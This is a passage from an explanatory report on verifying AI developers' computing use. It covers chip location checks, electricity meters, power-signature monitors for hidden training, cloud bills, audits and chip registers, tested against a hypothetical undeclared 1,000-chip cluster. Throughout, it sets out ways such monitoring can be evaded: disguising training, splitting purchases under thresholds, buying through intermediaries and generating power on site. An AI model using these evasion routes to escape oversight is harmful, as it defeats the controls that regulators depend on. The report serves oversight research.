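If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets a signed reply from a chip within 10 milliseconds, the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away and cannot be in mainland China. Replies to several servers narrow down the location. A slow reply is harder to interpret, because internet traffic often takes indirect routes. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that if the timings can't rule out a forbidden location, regulators could assume that the chip is there. The method fails if someone copies the chip's private key to a device elsewhere.

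Fleet Intelligence estimates location from such delays. According to PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs*, which cites Reuters, the estimates are about as accurate as those from looking up an internet address. They are useful for detecting chips in the wrong country but would not reliably show whether chips are in a declared cluster or in another building in the same city.

Nvidia introduced its monitoring software in December 2025 as an optional service that customers install themselves. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, doubted it would do much against smuggling, since operators could decline to take part. By early November 2026, Nvidia reportedly required cloud companies in Southeast Asia to enrol if they wanted to become official partners. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*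 adds that participation was otherwise voluntary and that Nvidia did not automatically receive every customer's location data.

On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the tool, so that the US Commerce Department could audit the identity and location of their chips. The tool already covered more than 100,000 processors, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia tightens export controls ahead of CEO Jensen Huang's Congress grilling*. That is probably a few per cent of the world's AI computing stock at most, based on Epoch AI's estimate of the total. Nvidia has not disclosed how it will enforce the requirement or what the penalties will be, as TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* points out.

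The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would put location checks into American law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. That version did not force manufacturers to add location tracking or remote shutdown, and existing business practices could count as a security mechanism, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). By November the Senate had included the act in its version of the annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

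In early December the last senator whose approval was needed agreed to include the act in the final defence package, according to unnamed sources cited by Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, though Congress had not yet passed the package. Eastland describes a requirement for advanced chips sent abroad to have "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism". The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* describes a stricter duty, under which chipmakers would track the chips and tell the government if they suspected that prohibited users had them. An inventory check, by contrast, could be as simple as an occasional count.

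Even the stricter version would do little about shadow deployments at an American developer. Eastland's account covers chips sent abroad, and Nvidia's requirement covers foreign cloud companies. A developer using its own chips in Texas falls under neither. Verifying a chip's location also doesn't reveal what the chip is doing. The more useful result might be that manufacturers would get used to tracking individual chips after selling them.

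### Cost, secrecy and control

Industry groups have called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. Nvidia belongs to one of these groups, though it now requires some customers to use its own tracking tool. More ambitious features would cost more because companies would have to design, test and maintain them. But O'Gara and colleagues argue that leading AI chips are already so expensive that the extra cost might be a small percentage of the price.

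Interruptions could cost more than the hardware. Suppose sealed enclosures wrongly detect tampering an average of once every 100 years for each chip. The example company would have about 1,000 false alarms a year, or nearly three a day. If each false alarm destroyed a chip, the company would lose 1% of its chips every year. A milder response, such as erasing the keys and calling an inspector, would be cheaper but would leave a tampered chip usable in the meantime.

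A new chip design can also take years to reach production. Rapid growth makes this less of a problem for monitoring total capacity. If a developer triples its computing capacity every year, the chips it owned before the new design arrived will make up only a ninth of the total two years later. But the example company could build its side cluster with just 1% of those old chips.

AI companies also worry that receipts could reveal the size and timing of a training run, and a monitoring device with access to a model's weights would be an attractive target for thieves. O'Gara and colleagues warn that fear of leaks could speed up the race, as developers hurry to use their ideas before rivals learn them. The usual solution proposed is to process the details inside secure hardware and release only totals or yes-or-no answers. Limiting the rules to large clusters of AI chips would exempt ordinary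 computers. Secrecy and monitoring would still conflict to some extent, because developers may want to disconnect sensitive clusters from outside networks, while location checks and frequent reports need a connection.

The most serious objection is that a government that issues licences could use them to stop a critic's research or favour a friendly company, and a hacker who stole the licensing key could do the same. O'Gara and colleagues recall the Clipper chip of the 1990s, which would have given US government agencies a way to listen to telephone calls. Public opposition and technical weaknesses kept it from being widely adopted.

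Several safeguards could reduce this risk. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring more than one party to approve any enforcement action. Petrie and colleagues want the design to be open to inspection, and would let different groups control the rules, from the chip's owner to several states acting together. Nvidia chose a simpler safeguard for Fleet Intelligence, which can monitor chips but cannot disable them.

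Manufacturers need scrutiny too. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* notes that trusted execution environments are fast but require users to trust the vendor. Nvidia makes the chips, publishes the reference values and runs the service that compares them, and the largest AI developers are among its best customers. The problem is worse when a developer designs its own chips, as OpenAI and Meta have set out to do, because it could then control the keys used to verify its own claims. Baker and colleagues propose scanning finished chips and comparing them with the published design, but they list this as an unsolved research problem.

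Some safeguards against abuse also weaken the checks. If a chip stops working without a licence, its owner has to report, but the licence provider gains power over the owner's work. Limiting chips to reporting avoids giving anyone that power, but someone then has to find any chips that stop reporting.

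## Checking compute against electricity use

A chip that stops reporting still uses electricity, and the utility usually keeps its own record of how much the site uses. This record provides a check on an AI developer, which can configure its own logs and withhold its chips' receipts but doesn't own the utility's meter. However, the meter measures only the site's total use, and a small hidden job is a tiny part of that total.

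### From the chip to the electricity bill

An H100 draws up to 700 watts. The server that holds it also contains ordinary processors, memory and fans, and the data center needs other equipment to connect the servers and store data. Epoch AI multiplies chip power by 1.53 to cover the whole server, and by another 1.14 to cover the rest of the computing equipment, which gives about 1.22 kilowatts (kW) for each H100.

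Cooling and losses in power conversion come on top. The usual measure of this overhead is power usage effectiveness (PUE):

PUE = power used by the whole site ÷ power used by its computing equipment

A site with a power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.10 uses 10% more power than its computing equipment does. According to Mytton's *Data center energy and AI in 2025*, the average PUE across data centers fell from 2.5 in 2007 to 1.58 in 2023, and the big cloud companies have lower PUEs than that.

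With a PUE of 1.10, each H100 accounts for about 1.34 kW at the site meter. Epoch AI assumes a PUE of about 1.4 for AI data centers at full load, which would raise the figure to 1.7 kW. Epoch AI lists Colossus, xAI's supercomputer in Memphis, at 280 megawatts (MW). It had about 200,000 chips, so each accounted for 1.4 kW. The calculations below use 1.4 kW per chip.

| Where someone measures | What the reading includes | Who normally has the record |
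|---|---|---|
| Chip | The processor and its memory | The company, through software it controls |
| Server or rack | Chips, ordinary processors, memory and fans | The company, or the landlord if it rents space |
| Building | All computing equipment, plus cooling | The company or the landlord |
| Site meter | Everything the site takes from the grid | The utility |
| Electricity bill | The month's total | The utility and the company's accountants |
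| Generators on the site | Power that never passes through the grid | The company |

The more detailed an electricity reading is, the more likely the company controls it. A verifier who wants a record from outside the company can usually get only the site's total.

### Finding 1.4 MW in 140 MW

At 1.4 kW per chip, the example company's 100,000 chips draw 140 MW. The 1,000 chips doing unrecorded work draw 1.4 MW of that.

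If the company's PUE is 1.10, its computing equipment uses 127.3 MW and the rest goes to overhead. Suppose the PUE rises to 1.12 because of hot weather. The same computing now takes 142.5 MW at the site meter. The increase of about 2.5 MW is nearly twice what the hidden chips use, so the verifier can't tell from the site meter whether the company is running a secret project or its cooling system is working harder.

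Meters on each rack would remove most of this uncertainty, because they don't measure the building's cooling. A rack of 32 H100s draws about 41 kW when busy, and the hidden chips would fill about 31 racks. If the company had declared those racks idle, the meters would show that they were in use.

The readings would be much less useful if the company had declared the racks busy. A hidden job that replaces a declared one uses roughly the same power, so neither the rack meter nor the site meter changes much. A hidden job on chips that would otherwise have been idle raises the total, but by less than 1.4 MW, because idle servers also draw power. Companies may have plenty of idle time, since *From Chips to Grids*, published by interface, puts typical utilisation in clusters with several clients at 30–40%.

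A side cluster in another building does not change the main site's total electricity use. Its load appears on a different meter, which the verifier would first have to find.

### How much work a power reading allows

Since operations per joule vary with the work, even a perfect meter on every chip would leave a wide margin. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how wide it is. They took measurements on Nvidia A100s, the generation before the H100, and assumed that the verifier had already confirmed that the declared work took place. They then worked out how much extra computing could fit within the same energy reading:

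most hidden work = (uncertainty in the declared work's energy + uncertainty in the overhead) ÷ least energy per hidden operation

The hidden work must also fit into the time the declared work leaves free. In the worst case, this limited the hidden work to 1.16 times the chip's full capacity for declared work. The limit can exceed full capacity because the hidden work might use a simpler number format, which the chip processes twice as fast.

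This limit may be too pessimistic, since it assumes everything favours the company at once. But Kimpson and colleagues also ran two jobs that used the same total energy, one honest and one that included hidden work equal to 41% of the chip's capacity. The true worst case for this chip is therefore between 41% and 116%.

The limit falls to about 34% if the verifier re-runs the declared work and knows the clock speed the company used. Nobody can yet confirm that clock speed from outside, and without it the limit stays near 100%. Kimpson and colleagues lowered the limit to 5.9% by also assuming that the hidden work uses as much energy as the layers of a real language model and that the chip was busy throughout.

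The tests covered individual chips and don't give a limit for a whole data center. If the 5.9% figure applied to each of the example company's chips, it would leave room for work equal to that of 5,900 chips, almost six times the hidden amount.

### Recognising training from its power use

Power readings are better at showing what kind of work a chip is doing. Unlike inference, training includes weight updates. The speed of each update depends mainly on the chip's memory, so the update usually causes a brief dip in power.

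Four studies from 2026 tried to detect training from patterns like this. One, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026), used the chips' built-in sensors, which report power, temperature and other measurements once a second. Another, *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026), measured a single H200 with a probe clamped around its power cable, taking ten million readings a second.

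*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* describes a monitor on an H200 GPU's power cable that continuously compares the GPU's power signature with those of the declared work. It raises an alarm when they don't match, so the verifier doesn't need examples of every way to disguise undeclared work. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) used simulated data to try to detect training from a site's electricity meter.

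| Measurement | Sample | Main result | Result when the operator disguised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors in the chip | 1,404 runs on nine chip models | 98.2% accuracy at separating training from other work | 92.2% on average for kinds of disguise the classifier had not seen; 43–87% for the hardest |
| Probe on the cable, five seconds at a time | 930 ordinary and 680 disguised recordings | 97% accuracy at separating training, inference and non-AI work | At least 99% for three disguises; 48–88% for the fourth, or at least 98% with an added rule |
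| Probe on the cable, continuous | 23.4 hours of recordings | One false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work | Found all 188 scored episodes of training hidden within inference, typically within three seconds |
| Simulated site meter | Five-minute traces | Found at least 96% of training runs, with 1% false alarms | The best disguise hid up to 73% of five-minute periods, but 87% of such runs were caught within a day |

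Disguising training cut its speed by 28–69% in Gargiulo and Kulp's tests. Kimpson and colleagues found that the disguise that worked best against a site meter required 93% more computing to reach the same result, although they measured this on a very small model.

The chip's own sensors are the easiest to use, but the operator's software reads them and could report false values. Rahman and Tajdari therefore assume hardware that prevents tampering. A probe owned by the verifier avoids this problem, but someone has to install it on the company's machines and protect it.

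False alarms would be a serious problem at scale. One false alarm in 8.8 hours is too little data for a reliable rate, but if 100,000 chips each produced them that often, the verifier would receive about 11,000 an hour. It would have to look for groups of chips that triggered alarms together.

The continuous monitor also depends on good reference recordings of the declared work, which the verifier makes on the company's own chips. When a recording left out one kind of declared work, the monitor gave an alarm almost constantly, which made the mistake obvious. When the recording included undeclared training, the monitor could miss hidden training while giving no false alarms. Testing the monitor with known training can expose some of these failures, but not all.

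A site meter would have to take readings much more often than billing meters, which typically record consumption every 15 to 60 minutes. Kimpson and colleagues found that it needs at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. Large training runs repeat a cycle of computing and communication about once a second, and a slower meter would average out this pattern.

The smallest training run tested used 20% of the data center's AI load, which for the example company would be about 20,000 chips. A hidden run on 1,000 chips would be far smaller, and the company's declared training would produce similar cycles on the same meter. Some inference jobs and the chips' own power controls can also look like training. Batteries between the chips and the meter could smooth out these cycles, and a company might install them for legitimate reasons, because sudden swings in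 demand strain the grid. The verifier could then add a second meter between the batteries and the chips.

All four studies focus on detecting training. Hidden agents need only inference, so on a cluster that also serves customers, their power use could look much like that of the declared work.

### What utilities can learn from illegal mining

Utilities already search for hidden computers. Bitcoin miners run specialised machines around the clock, and some steal the electricity. Malaysia's national utility, Tenaga Nasional, found 13,827 premises using power illegally for mining between 2020 and August 2025, at a cost of more than $1 billion, according to DW.

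The utility installed meters at the substations that supply local lines. As Brave New Coin's *Malaysia Uncovers $1.11 Billion Crypto Power Theft Spanning 13,827 Illegal Mining Sites* explains, it compares the energy going into a line with the total on the customers' meters:

missing energy = energy entering the line − energy on customers' meters − normal losses

The Vibes' *TNB reports RM4.57 billion loss from illegal electricity use in cryptocurrency mining* (2025) adds that smart meters help the utility notice tampering. Neighbours also helped, and the utility received about 1,699 complaints related to mining between January 2020 and December 2024.

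The losses average about $80,000 per site. A side cluster of 1,000 chips would use about $1.2 million of electricity a year at ten cents per kilowatt-hour, so Tenaga Nasional has evidently found operations much smaller than such a cluster.

But it found them because they didn't pay. If the example company has a contract and a working meter for its side cluster, no energy is missing, so the calculation gives zero. The utility would still know that a customer was using a steady 1.4 MW, about as much as a thousand American homes. It might not know that the load came from AI chips, or which developer was using them, especially if another company's name was on the account. A verifier could ask utilities for a list of large, steady customers and investigate any it didn't recognise, but this would require legal authority over many businesses that have nothing to do with AI.

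### The turbines in Memphis

A company can also keep its electricity use out of the utility's records by generating its own power. xAI generated power on a large scale for its data center in Memphis, though the data center was publicly known.

Colossus opened in June 2024, before the local grid could supply all the power xAI wanted, so the company brought in gas turbines. In January 2025 it applied for air permits for 15 turbines that it said would be permanent, according to Gas Outlook. Local officials said only 15 were operating.

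The Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal group that campaigned against the pollution, arranged a flight over the site. Data Center Dynamics' *xAI doubles number of onsite gas turbines at Memphis data center* reported in April 2025 that the group's aerial photographs showed 35 turbines. Thermal images from that month showed 33 of them giving off heat, which suggested they were running. In a statement on 8 May, the Southern Environmental Law Center (2025) contrasted these images with the officials' claims.

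xAI said that its temporary turbines complied with the law. In July 2025 the county health department granted a permit for 15 turbines.

The dispute then moved across the state line to Southaven, Mississippi, where xAI built another gas plant for its second Memphis data center. Thermal drone footage from late January 2026 showed turbines running there without permits. Nearly two weeks earlier, the US Environmental Protection Agency had confirmed that such turbines needed a state permit in advance, according to Floodlight's *We caught Elon Musk's AI company flouting EPA rules*.

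The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, later sued xAI over 27 turbines at Southaven (Earthjustice, *NAACP Sues xAI for Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plant*). A month later, it asked the court for an emergency order and said that xAI had added more turbines without permits (Earthjustice, *NAACP Asks Court for Emergency Action to Stop Illegal Air Pollution*).

In both places, outsiders used heat to check a claim about power without the company's help. But the images couldn't show what the chips were doing, and the investigators already knew where to look. The turbines were also very large. *xAI is facing a lawsuit*, a news report on the Memphis site, puts their total capacity at over 400 MW, or more than 11 MW each on average. One turbine could power the example company's hidden chips eight times over. A 1.4 MW generator fits in a shipping container, and many data centers have backup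 diesel generators of about that size.

A verifier also can't rely on the utility's records alone. If the example company generated 10 MW of its own power, the utility would record 130 MW and miss the rest. The verifier would have to meter the generators as well, or check how much fuel the company bought.

### Estimating power from satellite images

Satellites can cover more ground than a hired plane. Epoch AI maintains a public database of the largest AI data centers, which it finds through news reports, satellite images and its earlier research. According to its *Methodology*, Epoch AI then combines images with permits and company disclosures to estimate each site's power and computing capacity.

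Cooling equipment is especially informative because nearly all the electricity that enters a data center leaves it as heat. Epoch AI counts the cooling units outside the buildings, measures their fans and estimates how much heat they can remove. Its researchers told TechSpot that the resulting capacity estimates can vary by a factor of two, depending on how fast the fans turn.

For the example company, an error of a factor of two in either direction would put the estimate between 70 and 280 MW. An outsider could use such an estimate to challenge a developer that declared 140 MW but had built 500 MW, but not to detect the 1.4 MW used by the hidden chips. The estimate is also of how much power a site could draw, not how much it is drawing on a given day.

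A separate site of 1.4 MW would be hard to pick out in satellite images, because it could occupy part of an ordinary warehouse or office building, with cooling units like those on nearby roofs. Satellite images are therefore most useful for finding large, purpose-built clusters, which take months to construct. Public lists of data centers wouldn't help much either. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that companies choose which locations to disclose, and that the lists vary in completeness and accuracy.

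### Energy reports required by law

A legal duty to report every data center would give verifiers a list to start from. In the European Union, a regulation that the European Commission adopted in 2024 requires operators to report any data center whose computing equipment has an installed power demand of at least 500 kW. Inside Energy & Environment's *New Sustainability Reporting Requirements for Data Centers in the EU* (2024) says the reports include the names of the operator and owner, the floor area and the installed power. Operators that did not already report to their own governments had to send their first reports by 15 September 2024.

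The threshold is low enough to include the side cluster. Its computing equipment would use about 1.27 MW, and even 400 H100s would exceed 500 kW. But the operator is responsible for reporting, and a company that wants to hide a cluster would leave it out. If someone later found the cluster, the missing report would at least be evidence of a violation.

The reports reveal very little about an unregistered workload in a declared data center. They cover annual energy use and efficiency, but interface points out that European monitoring doesn't cover how intensively a site uses its AI hardware. Operators must record where and how they took their measurements and keep those records for at least ten years, which could help an inspector check the totals. Outsiders see less, because the European database publishes only aggregated information.

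The United States has been slower to collect this information. In March 2026, the US Energy Information Administration (EIA, 2026) launched three pilot studies covering Texas, Washington state, and Northern Virginia with Washington, DC. It identified 196 companies and planned to ask each about the energy use of at least one data center in these areas. Participation was voluntary, and a company could answer every question about one site without mentioning its others.

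According to Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2026), the EIA told two senators that it planned a mandatory survey after its pilots, which were to finish by 30 September 2026. Whether the survey would cover a 1–2 MW site depends on the survey's size threshold and on whether companies must list all their sites. The pilots use a broad definition that includes parts of buildings, which would help with small clusters.

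Companies may resist a mandatory survey. In 2024 the EIA used emergency powers to start such a survey of cryptocurrency miners, but halted it after two mining companies sued, according to a news report by Kearney. The companies had called the survey rushed and invasive.

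## Checking compute against cloud bills, purchases and chip inventories

A small cluster may escape an energy survey, but someone has to sell or rent its chips to the developer. Sellers keep their own records because they want to be paid and their auditors check their sales. A verifier can compare those records with the developer's, a process accountants call reconciliation. The comparison is most useful when the two parties have different interests, because they are then less likely to cooperate on a false figure.

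### Where a side cluster would appear

Suppose the example company owns 99,000 declared chips and has another 1,000 undeclared ones. Assuming a round price of about $30,000 per H100-class chip, buying the undeclared chips would cost $30 million, excluding servers and cables. Renting them at $2 per chip-hour, the price Baker and colleagues use, would cost $1.46 million a month, or $17.5 million a year.

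The table shows what each record would contain. In the last column, the company owns and declares all 100,000 chips but hides only a job.

| Record | Who keeps it | Side cluster, bought | Side cluster, rented | Hidden job on declared chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips sold to the company | Chipmaker or server supplier | 100,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |
| Chips delivered to it | Shipping firm | 100,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |
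| Chips in racks at declared sites | Inspector | 99,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |
| Chip-hours billed in a month | Cloud provider | 0 | 730,000 | 0 |
| Payments for the 1,000 chips | Accountants and bank | $30 million, once | $1.46 million a month | Nothing extra |
| Monthly chip-hours the company reports | The company | 72.27 million | 72.27 million | 73 million |

If the company bought the chips, the sales record and the inspector's count differ by 1,000. If it rented them, nothing in the company's report matches the provider's bill. The hidden job causes no mismatch in any row.

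With a chipmaker's sales list, random inspections can also cover a side cluster. If the verifier picks 300 serial numbers from the list and asks to see each chip, it has a 95% chance of picking at least one from the side cluster. The company would then have to produce the chip or document where it went.

Totals are much less reliable than serial numbers. Suppose the company triples its fleet in a year and each new chip waits four weeks between delivery and installation. About 15,000 chips would be in storage at any time, so a shortfall of 1,000 in the racks would look normal. With serial numbers, the verifier could see that the same 1,000 chips had been listed as in storage for six months.

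Payments are a poor substitute for quantities too:

chip-hours bought = amount paid ÷ price per chip-hour

A company that rented 100,000 chips at $2 an hour each would pay $146 million a month. With a secret discount of 1%, the same money would buy about 737,000 more chip-hours, slightly more than 1,000 chips can supply in a month. The verifier therefore needs the provider's record of the chips and hours it supplied.

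The comparison can also fail if another company buys or rents the chips on the developer's behalf. The supplier's record would be accurate but would name a company the verifier had no reason to check.

### What a cloud provider can see

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that cloud providers should act as intermediaries between AI companies and regulators. Governments already use private firms this way. Airlines check passengers' identities, and banks keep records of their customers to help prevent money laundering.

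A cloud provider knows who pays the bill, which chips it has assigned to that customer and for how long. It also has basic technical data on how its hardware is used. Heim and colleagues think this is probably enough to estimate how much computing a job consumed and to classify the job roughly, for example as large-scale training or inference. Without access to the customer's code and data, a provider can't confirm what data went into a model or whether the customer ran a particular safety test. Making the classification robust against evasion is also an unsolved problem, according to Heim and colleagues.

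For a rented side cluster, the most useful information is a simple count of the chips the provider has assigned to the customer. A report of 1,000 chips assigned to the example company would reveal the cluster, whatever was running on it. But Heim and colleagues aim their proposal at customers whose jobs cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars or more. At $17.5 million a year, the side cluster would be near the bottom of that range, and the company could split it between two providers so that each half fell below it.

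An unregistered workload is much harder to find when it runs on capacity the company already rents. Large developers increasingly pay for reserved capacity whether they use it or not. According to *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, a September 2026 Reuters report published by CNA, about 80% of Anthropic's planned spending was non-cancelable or due regardless of usage. Under such a contract, the bill for 1,000 chips is the same whether they run a declared job, run a hidden one or sit idle. The invoice therefore could not show that the chips were busy, though the provider's technical data could.

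### The leaked Microsoft figures

In November 2025, leaked documents gave outsiders a rare look at a supplier's record of a leading developer's computing. In *Here's How Much OpenAI Spends On Inference and Its Revenue Share*, Ed Zitron, a technology blogger and critic of the AI industry, published figures for OpenAI's spending on inference at Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Briefly's *OpenAI has spent $12B on inference with Microsoft* describes the documents as internal Microsoft financial records.

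The figures were far higher than those in earlier press reports. In June 2026 Zitron also obtained OpenAI's audited accounts, which he published in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (2026). He says the Financial Times verified them independently. In the table, "cost of revenue" means what a company spends on serving its customers.

| Period | Inference on Azure, from the leak | Earlier press reports | Audited cost of revenue, all suppliers |
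|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $3.77 billion | $2 billion for inference | $2.65 billion |
| First half of 2025 | $5.02 billion | $2.5 billion for cost of revenue | Not published separately |
| First nine months of 2025 | $8.67 billion | None | Not published separately |
| All of 2025 | Not in the leak | None | $7.5 billion |

The leak also contained OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft, reportedly 20% of revenue. The payments implied that OpenAI had earned at least $4.33 billion in the first nine months of 2025, although the press had reported $4.3 billion for the first half alone. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that annual revenue was "well more" than $13 billion. *Leaked documents shed light into how much OpenAI pays Microsoft* (2025) cites an unnamed source's explanation that Microsoft had first deducted what it owed OpenAI under other agreements. The audited accounts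 put 2025 revenue at $13.07 billion, so the leaked payments gave only a very low minimum.

The companies' responses are also unclear. Zitron wrote that both declined to comment to the Financial Times, but Briefly reported that Microsoft told the newspaper the numbers weren't quite right. The Decoder's *Leaked finances hint that OpenAI's inference may be swallowing its revenue* treats the figures as unconfirmed.

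The inference figures still don't match the audited accounts. OpenAI's expenses to Microsoft in 2025 were $17.2 billion, of which $10.59 billion was for research and development, leaving about $6.6 billion for everything else for the whole year. If the leaked inference figure of $8.67 billion is right and covers the same charges, OpenAI must have counted at least $2 billion of inference as research and development, a category Zitron had assumed was mostly training.

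This may have an ordinary explanation. Researchers constantly run models to test them and to generate training data, so inference can be a legitimate research cost. But at $2 per chip-hour, $2 billion would pay for more than 100,000 chips for a year, as many as the example company owns. Even with both the supplier's figures and the customer's accounts, an outsider can't tell what that computing was for.

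### Who supplies the main developers

Bills are useful evidence only if the provider is independent of its customer. Anthropic depends heavily on outside suppliers. Its October 2026 prospectus, the document a company publishes before selling shares to the public, describes the largest contracts. The amounts below come from the Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. TPUs are AI chips designed by Google.

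| Supplier | Hardware | Contract | Other ties to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | Leased TPUs | About $161.2 billion over five-year leases | Shareholder |
| SpaceXAI | Nvidia chips | Up to $120.5 billion, into 2029 | Rival developer |
| Google | TPUs | At least $114.5 billion, to 2033 | Major shareholder, rival developer |
| Amazon | Amazon's cloud, including its Trainium chips | At least $110 billion, to 2036 | Major shareholder, rival developer |
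| Microsoft | Nvidia chips | At least $44.9 billion, to 2033 | Shareholder, rival developer |
| Nscale | Nvidia chips | Up to $44.6 billion, into 2033 | |
| Lambda | Nvidia chips | About $41.3 billion, into 2034 | |
| AMD | AMD chips | Expected to exceed $20 billion, from 2027 | Shareholder |

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. At the offer price, Amazon and Google each held a stake worth more than $100 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Broadcom, AMD, Microsoft, Google's parent company Alphabet, Nvidia and the chip manufacturer TSMC bought shares in a $26 billion private sale alongside the public one. Google and Amazon hold non-voting shares, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. They therefore can't use those shares to direct the company but would lose money if a scandal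 hurt it.

A provider in this position has little financial reason to report a customer voluntarily. It might gain from exposing a customer that is also a rival developer, but that customer would have good reason to limit what the provider can see. Anthropic told investors that the incentives of Amazon, Google and Microsoft "may not be fully aligned" with its own. A regulator would do better to impose a legal duty to report, with penalties for false figures, than to rely on voluntary reports.

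OpenAI once relied mainly on Microsoft for computing, but in 2025 it signed large contracts with Oracle, CoreWeave, Nscale, SB Energy, Amazon and Google, according to SemiAnalysis' *Microsoft's AI Strategy Deconstructed*. The roughly $50 billion in computing commitments that Epoch AI estimates for 2026 would probably be spread over many of these suppliers. A verifier would need bills from all of them, but OpenAI's own list of suppliers could be incomplete, just as a list of jobs could. Searching the company's payments for unlisted computing suppliers would be a better test.

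Google designs its own AI chips, runs the data centers and develops the models, so no outside provider bills it for that work. Heim and colleagues cite Meta as a company that supplies computing mainly to itself. SpaceXAI, called xAI in earlier reports, owns large clusters and rents Nvidia chips to Anthropic while developing its own models. Heim and colleagues want the rules to cover internal supply, so that a company can't avoid them by claiming it has no customer. But the provider's report would then come from the developer itself, so the nearest independent records would be those of the companies that made or delivered the chips.

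Anthropic is moving in this direction too. *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity*, a UA.News summary of a Fortune report, describes a plan called Anthropic Direct. Outside partners would provide buildings, electricity and day-to-day operations, while Anthropic leased the computing capacity itself. Anthropic already uses its own software to distribute work among chips from several suppliers. A partner running the building could still count the racks, but Anthropic would hold the record of which job ran where.

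### What a prospectus and an audit reveal

A company that sells shares to the public has to disclose much more about its spending. Anthropic's filing of 10 November listed $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, almost all for computing and infrastructure, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Of that total, $70.7 billion was due by the end of September 2027. In September, Reuters had reported at least $518 billion. Anthropic signed more deals in between, but the two totals also differ in scope. The Reuters figure covered spending with six partners over a decade, while some of the commitments in the filing run until 2045.

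None of these totals gives the number of chips. According to Tom's Hardware, the prospectus lists the kinds of chips Anthropic uses but not the share of each or the power they draw. It also mentions other computing deals without describing them. A rented side cluster at $17.5 million a year would cost about 0.025% of the commitments due in the next year.

Anthropic's accounts show that it spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, including $2.38 billion to serve paying customers. Tom's Hardware estimates that training, research and internal use took at least $5.93 billion. Anthropic treats its computing as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and doesn't disclose how it divides the cost. Running a hidden internal model on 1,000 rented chips for six months would be counted under training, research and internal use, and would make up about 0.1%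 of the whole bill.

Anthropic also buys computing at short notice when demand exceeds its reserved capacity. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, puts this spending at $5 billion for the third quarter. A side cluster would be harder to spot among these purchases than among a few long contracts, because the purchases vary with demand. A thousand chips for three months would cost $4.4 million, less than a thousandth of that $5 billion.

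Financial auditors look mainly for errors large enough to influence investors, a standard called materiality. For a company that makes a loss, they often start from a threshold of 0.5–1% of revenue. On Anthropic's revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026, that threshold would be $166–332 million. Renting 1,000 chips over the same period would cost $13 million. Auditors can treat a smaller misstatement as serious if it was deliberate, but an audit designed to find larger errors could miss it.

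A company's accounts can be correct even if it has not declared all its compute. If it rents an undeclared cluster, pays the invoice and records it as a research expense, the auditor has no reason to ask whether the cluster appears in a report to an AI regulator. An auditor might notice a payment to a supplier with no contract, or chips on an invoice that are missing from the company's equipment register, but would be unlikely to notice a hidden job on a chip that was properly bought and recorded.

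A verifier with access to a developer's financial records could compare them with its safety reports to find unreported clusters. The developer's leaders may face only a modest penalty for leaving a cluster out of a safety report, but hiding its cost from auditors could amount to financial fraud. They may therefore record the payment truthfully even while they hide the cluster from the verifier.

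A supplier's accounts can also reveal a deal before the customer's do. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* notes that a contract worth a reported $1.25 billion a month first appeared in a filing by SpaceX, the supplier, while Anthropic's own filing was still confidential. Anthropic wasn't hiding the deal from a regulator, and the deal had to appear in both companies' documents because both were preparing to sell shares. Most small suppliers publish nothing comparable, and a contract for 1,000 chips would be too small for a large supplier to mention.

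### A register of AI chips

A chip register would turn these scattered records into one list. Each chip would have an entry with its serial number, owner and location, and the owner would have to report every sale, move or disposal. For each company, the verifier could then check:

expected chips = opening stock + chips acquired − chips sold − chips scrapped

Scher and Thiergart think tracking chips is more reliable than searching for secret data centers. The supply chain for AI chips is narrow, so inspectors could start at the factories. Secret data centers may be hard to find, and a developer can split one training run across several small ones.

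Their low-tech version could begin immediately if governments and companies allowed it. Inspectors would visit data centers, count the chips and install cameras to check that none left. The example company's declared chips would fill about 3,100 racks, at 32 chips per rack. One inspector spending a minute on each rack could count them in a little over 50 hours. The inspectors would then have to compare their count with a list of chips sold.

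The hardest part may be recording the AI chips that already exist, because manufacturers sold them without a shared register. If a new register failed to locate 1% of Epoch AI's estimated total, the missing chips would be equivalent to 200,000 H100s, enough for 200 side clusters. A register could work well for new chips but, like chip licences, it would leave old ones available for a side cluster.

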